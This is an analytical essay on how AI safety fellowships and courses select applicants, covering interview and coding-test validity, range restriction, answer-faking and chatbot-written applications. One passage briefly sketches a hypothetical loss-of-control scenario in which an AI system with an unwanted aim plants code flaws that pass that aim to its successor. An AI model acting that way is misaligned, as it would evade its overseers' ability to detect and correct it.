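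BlueDot Impact assumes a bit more agreement in its course description. As of December 2026, it describes the intended participant in *AGI Strategy* as someone who doesn't think the people building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well, and who wants to change that. Emil could believe this while doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who thought the AI companies were handling things well might not apply. On the same page, BlueDot tells applicants, "We don't care about your CV", and lists teachers, lawyers and community organisers among recent participants.

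BlueDot Impact's advice to applicants for its *Technical AI Safety* course is based on about 1,000 applications. Most of the people it rejected had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked technical readiness or shown too little commitment to making AI safer. Strong applicants named specific risks that concerned them, which comes closer to rewarding stated concern than anything in MATS's composite score. They also wanted to contribute to safety techniques and could show that they had worked with technical ideas as well as read about them. Someone without a technical job might show this by training a small neural network or writing an explanation of how something works.

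Clara would do much better on commitment at BlueDot than at MATS, because she has given notice at her job and BlueDot counts setting aside substantial time or money for a move into AI safety as evidence of commitment. The top 20% of applicants were ready for bold steps such as leaving a job or founding an organisation. Clara would still have to show some technical knowledge and be more specific about what worries her. Ana would easily pass on technical readiness, but might need to explain how her experiments relate to catastrophic risks.

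BlueDot Impact's advice on technical background is a little inconsistent. On its course page, it tells applicants that a two-hour online course will give them enough background, but in its advice on rejections, it says strong applicants had experience of machine learning from work, study or their own projects. An applicant could easily meet the published minimum and still lose a place to people with far more background.

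The clearest invitation to disagree is in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course. It requires no technical qualification or earlier course, but BlueDot asks people to come ready to read critically and to "defend and revise your views". That instruction describes engagement with arguments well, but it is meant for participants and may not be what reviewers score.

In *Faked Out*, an applicant describes being rejected from the technical course. The applicant had worked in safety, though not AI safety, for more than a decade, had read books about AI and had made a mobile app with the help of an AI coding tool. After a few months, BlueDot sent a rejection with no individual feedback and a link to its general advice. The applicant, who had been unable to explain to a friend how the app worked on two kinds of phone, recognised all the faults the advice described and concluded that BlueDot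 had seen through the application.

That may be true, but BlueDot's advice could apply to almost anyone it rejected, and applicants chose which parts fitted them. Someone with excellent technical skills who had written a bad application would have received the same link and might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Applicants' past actions could predict what they do after a course better than the 2024 ratings predicted what they did during it. Someone who has already organised a reading group will probably organise another. But if BlueDot mainly admits people who would have acted anyway, their later success won't show how much the course helped them.

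### The Yale interviews

Student effective altruism groups run discussion courses that they usually call fellowships, though these are much more like BlueDot's courses than like MATS. Yale's group chose its participants more carefully than most, and had advised other groups to do the same. It then noticed that a few people who had barely got in became some of its most involved members.

McCurdy and Woodside, writing for the Yale group, compared applicants' interview scores with their later engagement. Interviewers had rated each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities and added up the ratings, and the group had admitted roughly the top 15 each time. McCurdy and Woodside then ranked the members of each cohort by how involved they became. Those who became president of the group ranked highest, followed by those who joined its executive team. People who did things such as leading discussions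 or attending events ranked lower, and those who dropped out and never came back ranked last.

| Cohort | Applicants interviewed | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

McCurdy and Woodside concluded that the scores had not predicted what they were meant to. For the next round, the Yale group decided to stop ranking applicants and admit everyone who met a basic standard, or guarantee them a later place if there wasn't room. Applicants had to complete the form, turn up to the interview and be willing to commit the time. They also could not say anything that directly conflicted with effective altruism, because the group took such statements as a sign that they wouldn't be receptive.

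David Moss objected that the group had studied only people with high scores, which might have hidden a real relationship, a problem known as range restriction. Another commenter, David Bernard, compared this to the NBA, where height has little to do with pay among players but teams aren't wrong to choose tall people.

McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts, so their sample wasn't limited to the strongest applicants. They accepted that selection could be a serious problem for summer 2020. They couldn't solve it simply by measuring engagement among rejected applicants, because the fellowship itself was supposed to make people more engaged. They knew of only about three people who had become involved after a rejection, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

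Range restriction would weaken the relationship between interview scores and engagement in every cohort, but wouldn't remove it. Suppose that both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4 among everyone interviewed, which would make the interviews quite useful. By a rough calculation, admitting the top 15 of 22 would reduce the correlation among those admitted to about 0.29, and admitting the top 15 of 40 would reduce it to about 0.23.

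Yale's four correlations average about −0.05. If each cohort had 15 people, the 95% interval for that average would run from roughly −0.33 to 0.24. A correlation of 0.4 among all interviewed applicants would therefore be a little surprising, but 0.2 would easily fit the results. The Yale interviews probably didn't predict engagement very well, though they could have had some predictive value.

In the comments, one reader also noted the wide intervals and said the data left a substantial chance of a strong positive relationship. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had never claimed to show there was no relationship. They said interviews took a lot of time and could introduce unconscious bias, and that they had seen no benefit after four cohorts. Their argument is reasonable for a volunteer group with enough facilitators to teach everyone, but a programme with 20 applicants for every place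 would still have to choose somehow.

The measure of engagement favours people who like organising things, and a fellow who left Yale's group to do excellent work elsewhere could rank near the bottom. Engagement may also have varied too little in summer 2020 for scores to predict it well, since ten of the 12 fellows from Northeastern, Yale and McGill joined the boards of their local groups. One organiser attributed that cohort's success partly to careful selection and partly to students having a lot of free time during the pandemic.

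Another possible explanation is that the "experience" score, which was meant to favour newcomers, counted against the people most likely to stay. A commenter who had seen the criteria suspected that people already deeply interested in effective altruism had scored badly on it and had then become very involved.

### The LSE group discussions

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) repeated the analysis with its own introductory fellowship and got more encouraging results. It had too many applicants to interview individually, so it watched them in online groups of four to six, with a facilitator who took notes and rarely spoke. The applicants discussed an article on a topic such as moral uncertainty, then estimated a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in London. They also considered whether it is better to remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere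 or save a child from malaria.

Readers separately rated each written application for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and understanding of effective altruism. To show open-mindedness, for example, applicants described a time when evidence had changed their minds.

The group interviews predicted how well people contributed to discussions on the course. People who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview scored about 0.74 standard deviations higher for discussion, after controlling for their written score. None of the written ratings predicted discussion quality. The interview and prior understanding of effective altruism were useful predictors of overall performance, which combined discussion and engagement, but ratings of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment were not.

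When engagement was considered alone, the total application score didn't predict it, much as at Yale. People rated higher for altruism and prior understanding got more involved in the LSE group, but, oddly, people rated higher for open-mindedness and commitment got less involved. The organiser who did the analysis suggested that open-minded people might prefer to read widely, or that committed people might have spent their spare time on the optional readings, but thought the small sample was the most likely explanation.

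A commenter suggested that the ratings might have measured something else, such as a willingness to give in to social pressure. This is plausible because an applicant who knows what the application's reader hopes for can find a suitable story about changing their mind, while someone who changes their mind often may not remember a good example.

The small sample also inflates the headline figures. The total application score explained about 35% of the variation in overall performance, while the interview and the five written ratings, entered separately, explained 69%. Adding predictors never worsens a model's fit to its own data, and with 16 people, six random predictors would explain 40% of the variation on average. The organiser's recommendation to rely almost entirely on interviews needs testing on another cohort.

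LSE had also rejected about 60% of its applicants, so range restriction applies here too. If anything, this makes the result for discussion more impressive, because the interviews still distinguished between people who had mostly done well in them. But the people who judged the interviews probably also judged some of the later discussions, and a facilitator who liked someone's comments in the interview might have been inclined to like their later comments too.

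It isn't surprising that how people did in one discussion predicted how they did in others. BlueDot's result was similar in one respect, since its ratings predicted whether facilitators would recommend someone but not whether that person would do a good project. Both groups were best at predicting what other people would think of a participant. That matters in a course made up largely of conversation, but it may have little to do with the work participants do afterwards.

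Of the measures in these studies, the LSE written ratings for altruism and commitment come closest to testing stated concern, and they didn't predict overall performance. But they came from a general course on doing good, and the altruism rating counted evidence such as an internship at a charity. Worry about AI could work differently, so these results don't show whether an applicant's fear of AI would lead them to do the reading.

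BlueDot could use something like the LSE interview to see how Emil argues with people who disagree with him, which a form can't show, but this would take much longer than reading applications. Reading 1,000 written applications takes about 40 hours, at two or three minutes each. Interviewing the same people in groups of five for an hour would take 200 hours of facilitators' time, enough to lead all the discussions for 20 groups on the *AGI Strategy* course.

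## Can reviewers tell a considered view from the expected answer?

Most programmes decide whom to interview from applicants' answers to form questions such as "Which risks from AI concern you most, and why?" A good answer might come from someone who has thought hard about the arguments, someone who is very worried, or someone who has found out what reviewers hope to hear.

Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme in Berkeley for mid-career and senior professionals who want to move into AI safety, had to deal with this in the summer of 2026. More than 700 people applied to its first cohort. In its announcement, it asked for clear signs of competence in the applicant's current career, a desire to improve the world, and knowledge of the basics of AI safety. Applicants also had to be able to "articulate their concerns around serious risks from AI". This last requirement combines engagement with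 concern, since someone who understood the arguments but was unconvinced would have no concerns to articulate.

### What Lateral's reviewers rewarded

Jacob, one of the organisers, later published notes for rejected applicants. Applicants who were clearly good at their jobs stood out, but others could make up for inexperience with thoughtfulness and an understanding of the field. Lateral interviewed nearly everyone who stated the field's priorities clearly. Most of the applicants who fell short hadn't "internalized" those priorities.

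Jacob doesn't list the priorities, but the advice gives a good idea of them. Applicants should look into neglected risks, which often means future ones, because companies and governments already put more effort into current risks. They should also learn to reason in a scope-sensitive way, taking account of how much harm a risk could do.

Jacob wanted applicants to be authentic, but some seemed to be guessing at the "correct" answers. Jacob says the organisers cared about thoughtfulness rather than memorised language. Reviewers gave higher marks to applicants who explained step by step how a risk could lead to harm than to those who spoke only in general terms.

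Jacob recommends LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast and the scenarios published by the AI Futures Project. Anyone who follows them will learn which risks the field prioritizes. An applicant who then prioritizes the same risks may have been persuaded or may have learned the expected answer, and could write the same words in either case.

Farid, the invented applicant who ranks job losses and biased decisions above loss of control, might write:

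> I spent nine years in a benefits office. We brought in a model to flag fraud, and it stopped payments to families who had done nothing wrong. Staff could overrule it if they justified each decision in writing, but within a year almost nobody did. I put this kind of harm first because it is already happening. Most of what I have read about AI taking control leaves out how people stop checking its decisions.

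Another invented applicant, Greta, might write:

> Loss of control is the most important risk, followed by engineered pandemics. Both could affect everyone alive and all future generations, yet very few people work on them. Bias and job losses are serious, but governments and companies already have reasons to deal with them.

Greta states the priorities clearly and would probably get an interview. Farid might well not get one, although he says more than she does about how people lose control of a system.

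Reviewers could misjudge Greta too. She may have spent two years on the question and reached the usual view because she found the arguments good. People who agree with a field for good reasons tend to sound like others in it, so a reviewer trying to catch recited answers could mark her down.

Scope-sensitive reasoning doesn't settle which ranking of risks is right. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people amounts to a million expected deaths, which is far worse than a harm certain to kill 10,000. Someone who puts the chance at 0.001% gets 1,000 expected deaths and ranks the two in the opposite order using the same method. Reviewers can't tell from a ranking which probabilities a person had in mind, and MATS's risk-ranking score has the same limitation.

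A mistake about Farid would be harder to correct than one about Greta. If Greta is reciting, an interviewer can find out by asking why she puts pandemics second, but Farid doesn't get an interview. Excellent interviewers would therefore help Lateral avoid accepting people who had only memorised the answers, but wouldn't help it find people it had wrongly turned away.

It's also hard to know how good the reviewers were at spotting guesses, because Jacob gives impressions rather than counts, and an applicant who guessed well would have seemed thoughtful. Jacob accepts that reviewers probably misread a handful of the people they rejected.

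### Why a small programme might ask anyway

Jacob's reply to someone like Farid is that the AI safety field is currently built to support work on certain concerns, and that many valid risks are better suited to adjacent fields. Farid might do excellent work for a regulator or a digital-rights group. Lateral had three days to introduce participants to people from organisations such as MATS, BlueDot and the UK's AI Security Institute. If none of these organisations would hire Farid to work on the problem he cares about, attending would do him little good and would take a place from another applicant.

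This is a good argument for a small programme. But it means that the question about risks partly tests whether an applicant suits the available jobs, which isn't the same as thoughtfulness. Lateral could ask about suitability directly by describing the work its guests do and asking applicants which parts they could contribute to. Farid could then point out that staff who stop overruling software are a problem for anyone designing human oversight of AI, without pretending that he had changed his mind about which risk comes first.

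Lateral Workshop's selection of applicants is also in some tension with its stated reasons for existing. Its announcement lists difficulty understanding the field's priorities first among the barriers professionals face, and promises to help with it. Yet failing to understand those priorities was the main reason applicants missed out. The announcement also criticises AI safety hiring rounds for relying heavily on in-group signals, which may correlate with good work without causing it and which count against people from outside the field's main culture. Jacob guesses that people pick up the priorities by "diffusion" from many sources. They probably pick up the in-group signals the same way.

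Lateral could fairly answer that someone who had read nothing would spend the three days catching up, and Jacob doesn't think the reading takes unreasonably long. But if the aim is to find people who can understand the priorities quickly, reviewers could make Greta's head start matter less by sending every applicant the same few pages and asking for a response, much as the LSE group gave its applicants an article to discuss.

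### Guessing what an organisation wants

Job applicants commonly adjust their answers to suit an employer. In the six studies in *Faking to Fit in*, Roulin and Krings (2020) found that applicants worked out an ideal personality from what they knew of an organisation's culture, then changed their answers on personality questionnaires to match. The effect was only slightly weaker after allowing for people's tendency to choose organisations that share their values. Roulin and Krings stress that dishonest people aren't the only ones who do this.

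The evidence is a little mixed. *The Effect of Organizational Culture on Faking in the Job Interview* (Canagasuriam and Roulin, 2021), which reports a later experiment, found that an organisation's culture didn't affect how much applicants faked. It did affect what they faked, but only indirectly, through their idea of the ideal candidate. If that holds for AI safety, a programme that says it cares about neglected future risks won't necessarily get more insincere answers, but the insincere ones will be about those risks.

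Published advice can therefore make the expected answer less informative. Suppose that 140 of 700 applicants have thought the question through, and that 80% of them (112) give the expected ranking, as do 10% of the other 560 (56). Two-thirds of the applicants who give that ranking have then thought the question through. If the organisers' advice raises the 10% to 30%, the 56 become 168, and the share falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, and advice also helps thoughtful people who had misunderstood the question.

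Being good at guessing what a question is testing may itself be a useful skill. In *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?*, Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues (2015) put 101 students through a simulated selection process for a sales manager job. Interviewers described awkward situations and asked the students what they would do. The students later responded to filmed situations, including the ones from the interview, and wrote down what they thought each situation was testing. Those who guessed better did better in both the interview and the filmed situations, and this partly explained why the interview predicted performance.

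This makes sense, because a sales manager has to work out what customers want. The same skill would probably help someone who builds coalitions or handles the media, as Lateral wanted people to do. It would be less help to a researcher whose results are unwelcome. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) similarly calls it "too simplified" to say that faking makes interviews worse at predicting performance, because the answer depends on the kind of performance.

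Research on university admissions is more discouraging about written statements of motivation. In *Using personal statements in college admissions*, Niessen and Neumann (2022) studied 806 statements of about 250 words from applicants to a psychology degree in the Netherlands. One pair of readers gave each statement an overall rating for suitability. Another pair used set scales to rate five qualities, including motivation for the subject and writing skill. The scales helped readers agree, raising the reliability of a single reader's rating from 0.32 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

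But agreement didn't make the ratings more accurate. With or without the scales, their correlation with first-year grades was 0.09, so they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in grades. They did not predict who would drop out. Range restriction can't explain this, because the university hadn't used the statements to choose its students.

Psychology grades are a weak guide to how someone would do in an AI safety career. But the statements of motivation didn't predict who dropped out, which is a reasonable test of whether they predict persistence better than performance. A more detailed rubric might therefore get Lateral's reviewers to agree about Farid and Greta without making their judgments any more accurate.

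### Costly signals of commitment

One remedy is to look at what applicants have done. Jacob encouraged them to mention things they had done that took effort and showed commitment to changing career, such as organizing a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. The idea is that someone who doesn't really care wouldn't go to the trouble. Six months of running a reading group is much harder to fake than Greta's ranking, which she could copy from a website in five minutes.

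Running a reading group or studying for months is good evidence that an applicant will put in effort, but weaker evidence of why. One applicant might run a reading group because she enjoys the papers, and another who has just lost a job may have plenty of time to study. These activities also don't show how well a person reasons, since it's possible to spend six months reading only one side of an argument.

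The size of the sacrifice also depends on a person's circumstances. For a software engineer with savings and no children, three months of unpaid study might mean a smaller deposit on a flat. A nurse who supports two children couldn't do it at all, and one free evening a week might be a greater sacrifice for her. A reviewer who compares three months with one evening will think the engineer cares more. Lateral Workshop acknowledges this problem by listing lack of free time and financial risk among the barriers to changing career. Reviewers could ask what applicants have done with the time and money they had, but the nurse would then have to describe her family's finances to get credit.

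Rewarding sacrifice may also work against open-mindedness. Clara has given notice at her job because she believes AI could kill everyone she loves. If she came to doubt this, she would have to admit she had quit for a bad reason, so she has more to lose from changing her mind than Emil does. Jacob also favoured applicants who had thought clearly about their next steps and about why Lateral would help them more than another programme, which is close to BlueDot's "path to impact" question.

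### Asking how the harm would happen

Reviewers can learn more from an applicant's reasons than from the ranking. Greta could replace her first sentence with an account of how people might lose control of AI. She could write that companies use AI systems to write the code for the next systems, and that people can no longer check all of it. A system that picked up an unwanted aim in training could leave a flaw in that code that passes the aim on to its successor, and people might not notice until the successor is running something they can't easily switch off.

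Each of these steps could be wrong, so a reviewer can ask Greta which one she doubts most and why. If she says that systems may not keep the same aims across very different tasks, she has probably thought about the argument. Emil has already made that objection, so he would do well on this question without being worried about AI.

Some experimental evidence supports asking applicants for detail. Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021), in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire*, studied 182 students in practice job interviews. Afterwards the students reported how much they had faked, which included falsely claiming to share an organisation's values. Faking directly raised interviewers' ratings, but students who faked more also gave less plausible answers and had more trouble expressing themselves. Interviewers rated implausible answers lower, which offset some of the benefit. Asking for more detail gives a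 person who is faking more chances to sound implausible. However, these students answered aloud, while someone filling in a form has days to make a story plausible.

Greta could also memorise the whole account, since published scenarios describe similar events step by step. It's harder to prepare for a change to the story. An interviewer could ask what she would worry about most if every company agreed to have people review all the code. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* warns applicants that a weak answer recites correct concepts by rote. A strong one might set out how the applicant understands the question, what else they would need to know, what they would do first, and what they are unsure about. People can memorise this structure too, but applying it to an unfamiliar problem takes some thought.

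On the Residency track for people who want to develop a research programme or an organisation, MATS asks applicants what they will test or accomplish in their first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. This is a particularly good question because the answer depends on the project, so applicants can't look up a standard one.

Open questions can also reveal more than checkbox lists, such as the list of past activities that MATS learned so little from in summer 2026. But somebody has to read the answers, and reading 700 applications at 15 minutes each would take 175 hours.

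### Answers written by language models

Chatbots are also good at answering open questions. Lateral discouraged applicants from using language models but didn't forbid it. Jacob reports that applications written by the models consistently did worse, because the models made people sound alike in their reasoning as well as their tone. Using one made a weak application slightly better, but still far from good enough. It moved a strong application towards the average and might remove the insight that would have earned an interview.

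In summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check, 37% had at least one answer that Pangram flagged as machine-written. It flagged 22% of applicants' explanations of their top three risks, where a reviewer would look for a considered view, and about half of the answers to the technical governance questions.

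Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanations Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanations seemed entirely human. In an overview of its analyses, MATS concludes that reviewers were implicitly penalising machine-written text. It is more cautious in the detailed analysis, where it says the data can't show whether reviewers marked such text down or the answers were worse. Flagged applicants also had lower composite scores, which came from language models' grades, so human dislike of chatbot prose is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among empirical finalists, the Pangram result predicted whom mentors ranked only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.552).

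MATS also warns that Pangram can make mistakes, especially about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own writing. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, a study of a teaching fellowship in Ghana, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) ran Pangram on essays from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It didn't give any of them more than a 44% chance of being machine-written, so it seems unlikely to flag someone who hasn't used a chatbot at all. But it could still flag an applicant who wrote an answer and then asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

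Like an AI safety programme, the Ghanaian fellowship asks for essays on motivation and on how far applicants share its values. It had treated the effort of writing them as a sign of motivation. By 2023, about 60% of applicants submitted at least one essay written by a language model. Human graders at first gave these essays much higher marks than the others. As they read more applications, they grew suspicious and the gap halved, although the grading rules didn't cover chatbots. Two equally good applicants could therefore get different marks because a grader read one application in the first week and the other in the third.

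Chatbots can make good writing less informative even when nobody penalises it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied programmers bidding for jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, employers would pay substantially more for workers who closely tailored their applications to the job. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it tended to do the job well. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job, and employers cared much less about it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications became useless as a signal, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

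Explaining why one cares about AI risk used to take effort too, and that effort was part of what made the explanation convincing. MATS has tried to preserve that effort by monitoring winter 2027 fellowship applications for language model use and warning that it may disqualify people who use the models without permission. It doesn't say whether correcting grammar counts. For its Residency, MATS lets applicants use AI tools if they say how, and non-native speakers may use them to make their English clearer. Reviewers are meant to assess the applicant's own reasoning and judgement. That seems fairer to applicants who only want their grammar fixed, but it depends on applicants being honest about how much help they had.

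*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that other employers gave less weight to tailored cover letters and more to workers' reputations, which are harder to fake. In AI safety, the nearest thing to a reputation is a reference from someone already in the field, but many of the professionals Lateral hopes to attract don't know anyone who could write one.

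## Do the qualities that win a fellowship place go with good work in it?

During the programme, MATS mentors rate their fellows out of ten on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The first two ratings measure ability, the third covers part of what engaging with arguments requires, and the fourth comes closest to measuring concern. MATS averages the four into an overall rating.

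The analyst who studied the summer 2026 round also compared these ratings with the applications of fellows in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The summer 2026 cohort, the tenth, had no ratings yet, so the analyst couldn't test the composite score or the risk-ranking score this way.

### The coding test

Applicants to all three earlier cohorts took the same test, made by the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how well the test predicted admission with how well it predicted mentors' overall ratings.

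| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Rank correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

People with high scores were much more likely to get in, probably because reviewers looked at the scores. Once in, they did no better than fellows with lower scores. Across the combined cohorts, the correlation between score and performance was about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05.

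The analyst calls this a robust finding, but range restriction could be hiding a real relationship. Suppose coding scores had a correlation of 0.2 with later performance among all applicants, and MATS admitted the top 12% on an overall judgement that had a correlation of 0.45 with coding scores and 0.5 with later performance. Among the fellows, coding scores and performance would then correlate at only about 0.02. If the correlation among all applicants had been 0.3, it would be about 0.14 among the fellows, which is hard to reconcile with the results.

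On those assumptions, the test was probably at most mildly useful for the whole pool. It might still have kept out people who couldn't program well enough to do the research. The results are stronger evidence against preferring an applicant with 580 points to one with 500 than against having a minimum score.

Beth Barnes, who ran an AI evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar experience in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. She nearly had a panic attack during the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp and thinks she probably scored below the usual threshold. On the course, she found she wasn't much slower than people with far better credentials.

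### Did good programmers care less?

The analyst also compared coding scores with each of the four ratings:

| Cohort | Domain skill | Research execution | AI safety knowledge | Mission alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Eighth | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Ninth | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent. That is fair for skill and execution, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative in every cohort. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.25, with an interval from roughly −0.38 to −0.11, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

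Perhaps people who are very good at programming tend to care less about AI safety. But the selection process could also have created this pattern. Imagine 25 applicants with marks from 1 to 5 for coding and for commitment, one applicant for each possible combination. Among all 25, the two marks are unrelated. A programme admits the six people whose marks add up to at least 8:

| Coding | Commitment |
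|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |

Among these six, the correlation is −0.5. The weakest programmer got in only because of strong commitment, and the least committed person got in only because of excellent coding. If something similar happened at MATS, its reviewers or mentors must have credited commitment or something that tends to go with it, such as experience in the field. The correlation is therefore some evidence that concern helped people get into these cohorts, although it can't show how much.

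This effect can also make a useful test look harmful. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated admissions to physics PhD programmes. The students had two unrelated strengths, such as test scores and research experience, and each explained a quarter of the variation in later performance. Programmes admitted 23% of the students under various rules. Among those admitted, the correlation between a strength and performance could be close to zero or negative, depending on the rule.

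When a programme gives one strength too much weight, that strength can correlate negatively with performance among the people it admits. Anyone admitted with a poor test score must be outstanding in some other way, and may do better than people admitted mainly for their scores. If this happened at MATS, it should give coding less weight, but the test would still provide some information about applicants.

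According to MATS, the 40 fellows in the ninth cohort with a referee from a university AI department had an average rating of 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. In the next cohort, though, applicants with such a referee were more likely than others to be ranked. Perhaps the explanation is similar, and an academic reference helped some people get in who were weaker in other ways. But this was one of seven comparisons between types of referee, and a gap this large could easily be luck.

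### Putting the whole application together

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicts mentors' overall ratings from several parts of the application at once. For the seventh cohort, the predictors were the coding score, level of education, and counts of the skills each applicant was familiar with, had applied, or was expert in. For the eighth and ninth, the analyst added the central reviewers' four scores, including the one for "AI safety motivation".

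That makes about five predictors for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. Fitting so many predictors to so few people inflates R-squared, as in the LSE study. The table shows roughly the R-squared that meaningless predictors would produce on average, and what is left of the reported R-squared after a standard correction.

| Cohort | Fellows | R-squared | Expected from luck alone | Corrected R-squared |
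|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The analyst writes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort. The analyst's own uncorrected figures for the eighth and ninth cohorts are both above 25%, though the corrected figures are all below it. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also gives smaller samples of 37 and 58 for the seventh and eighth cohorts. If those sample sizes are right, luck accounts for even more of the uncorrected figures.

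A corrected R-squared of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5, which would be very useful for choosing fellows. Because of range restriction, the relationship might be even stronger across all applicants. But MATS usually has to choose among strong applicants, so the results among fellows are quite relevant. The analyst thinks ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork, which fits the seventh cohort better than the eighth.

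Most of the predictive power seems to have come from the reviewers' four scores. According to MATS, these scores alone had an R-squared of 0.16 in the eighth cohort and 0.18 in the ninth, or about 0.12 in both after correction. Counts of applicants' skills, which a language model produced from their CVs, had an R-squared of only 0.05 and 0.06, close to what chance would give. A reviewer's judgment of how independently someone has worked is apparently more informative than a count of their skills.

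MATS gives no separate figure for how well the motivation scores predicted ratings. The analyst identifies research independence as a promising predictor and elsewhere praises publication record, but doesn't mention motivation in either place. If motivation had been an excellent predictor, the analyst would probably have said so. A modest effect could easily have gone unmentioned, and range restriction would have made it harder to see.

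Such studies can find little even when their samples are large. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues used data on thousands of former students of programmes that train doctors to do research. They found that measures such as grades and admission-test scores predicted neither performance during training nor later research careers. Range restriction may partly explain this, since all those students had been admitted.

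### What the mentors' ratings measure

A mentor's four ratings of a fellow tend to be similar. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports how much of the variation between fellows a single combination of the four ratings can capture. The best combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated, and all of it if they always rose and fell together. In the sixth to ninth cohorts, it captured between 60% and 69%, with each rating contributing about equally, so the average correlation between any two ratings must have been around 0.5.

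The analyst attributes this to a "halo effect", in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's ratings for others. Suppose Ana, the invented applicant who enjoys the problems, spends three months producing excellent experiments. Her mentor has never asked what she thinks about catastrophe, but finds her hard-working and reliable, and so gives her an 8 for mission alignment. Another fellow, who cares just as much but chose a project that failed, gets a 6.

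It's also possible that the qualities really go together. People who are worried about AI might work harder and read more, which would improve their research and their knowledge of the field. The correlation between ratings would look the same in both cases, so it can't show whether concern improves work.

This is harder to settle if the overall rating is the measure of success, because mission alignment makes up a quarter of that rating. If reviewers' motivation scores predicted overall ratings, this might only mean that reviewers and mentors agreed about who seemed committed. BlueDot's definition of a strong participant had a similar fault. MATS could instead check whether motivation scores predicted the ratings for research execution alone, although the halo effect could influence those too.

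The analyst goes too far in concluding that predicting the overall rating is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four ratings. Coding scores had almost no relationship with research execution but a clear negative one with mission alignment. A second combination of ratings accounted for 21–23% of the variation in every cohort. The analyst dismisses it partly because its share was small, but gives the figure as only 10–15%. Mentors may well have formed two overlapping impressions of each fellow, perhaps one of skill and one of commitment.

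Mentors also rate fellows they chose themselves, which may make them reluctant to give very low ratings. They also use the scale differently, so one mentor might give a 7 to someone who would get a 9 from another, and the gap would look like a difference between fellows. Answers on an application form couldn't be used to predict that gap unless they also predicted who the mentor would be.

### Research plans and publications

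Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with mentors' overall ratings. The rank correlation was 0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth. With fewer than 100 fellows in each cohort, these differences could easily be random, though the analyst describes them as a decline. Together, the results suggest a correlation of about 0.13.

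So the two measures of how well fellows were doing barely agreed. Someone can write a good plan and carry it out badly, or write a poor one and have the sense to abandon it. MATS also suggests that the ninth cohort's grading scheme, which considered how far a project might reduce AI risk, measured something other than the ability to carry out research. If so, applicants who understand the arguments well might do better on their plans than in their mentors' ratings.

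The analyst regards mentors' ratings as the "cleaner instrument", which is reasonable, since mentors see far more of a fellow's work. But the weak correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong. Range restriction probably weakens the correlation too.

The plan grades also had almost no correlation with publications, which depend less on a mentor's opinion. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the analyst used application data to predict who would publish after the programme, and got AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. The analyst warns that these scores are probably too high, because the model was built and tested on the same people.

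That problem is serious in the ninth cohort, where only 13 of the 87 fellows had published. By a rough calculation, nine predictors unrelated to publishing would reach an AUC of about 0.75 in such a sample, the same as the AUC MATS found. Reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to the predictions in the eighth and ninth cohorts. It's plausible that people who have published before will publish again, but these AUCs do little to confirm it.

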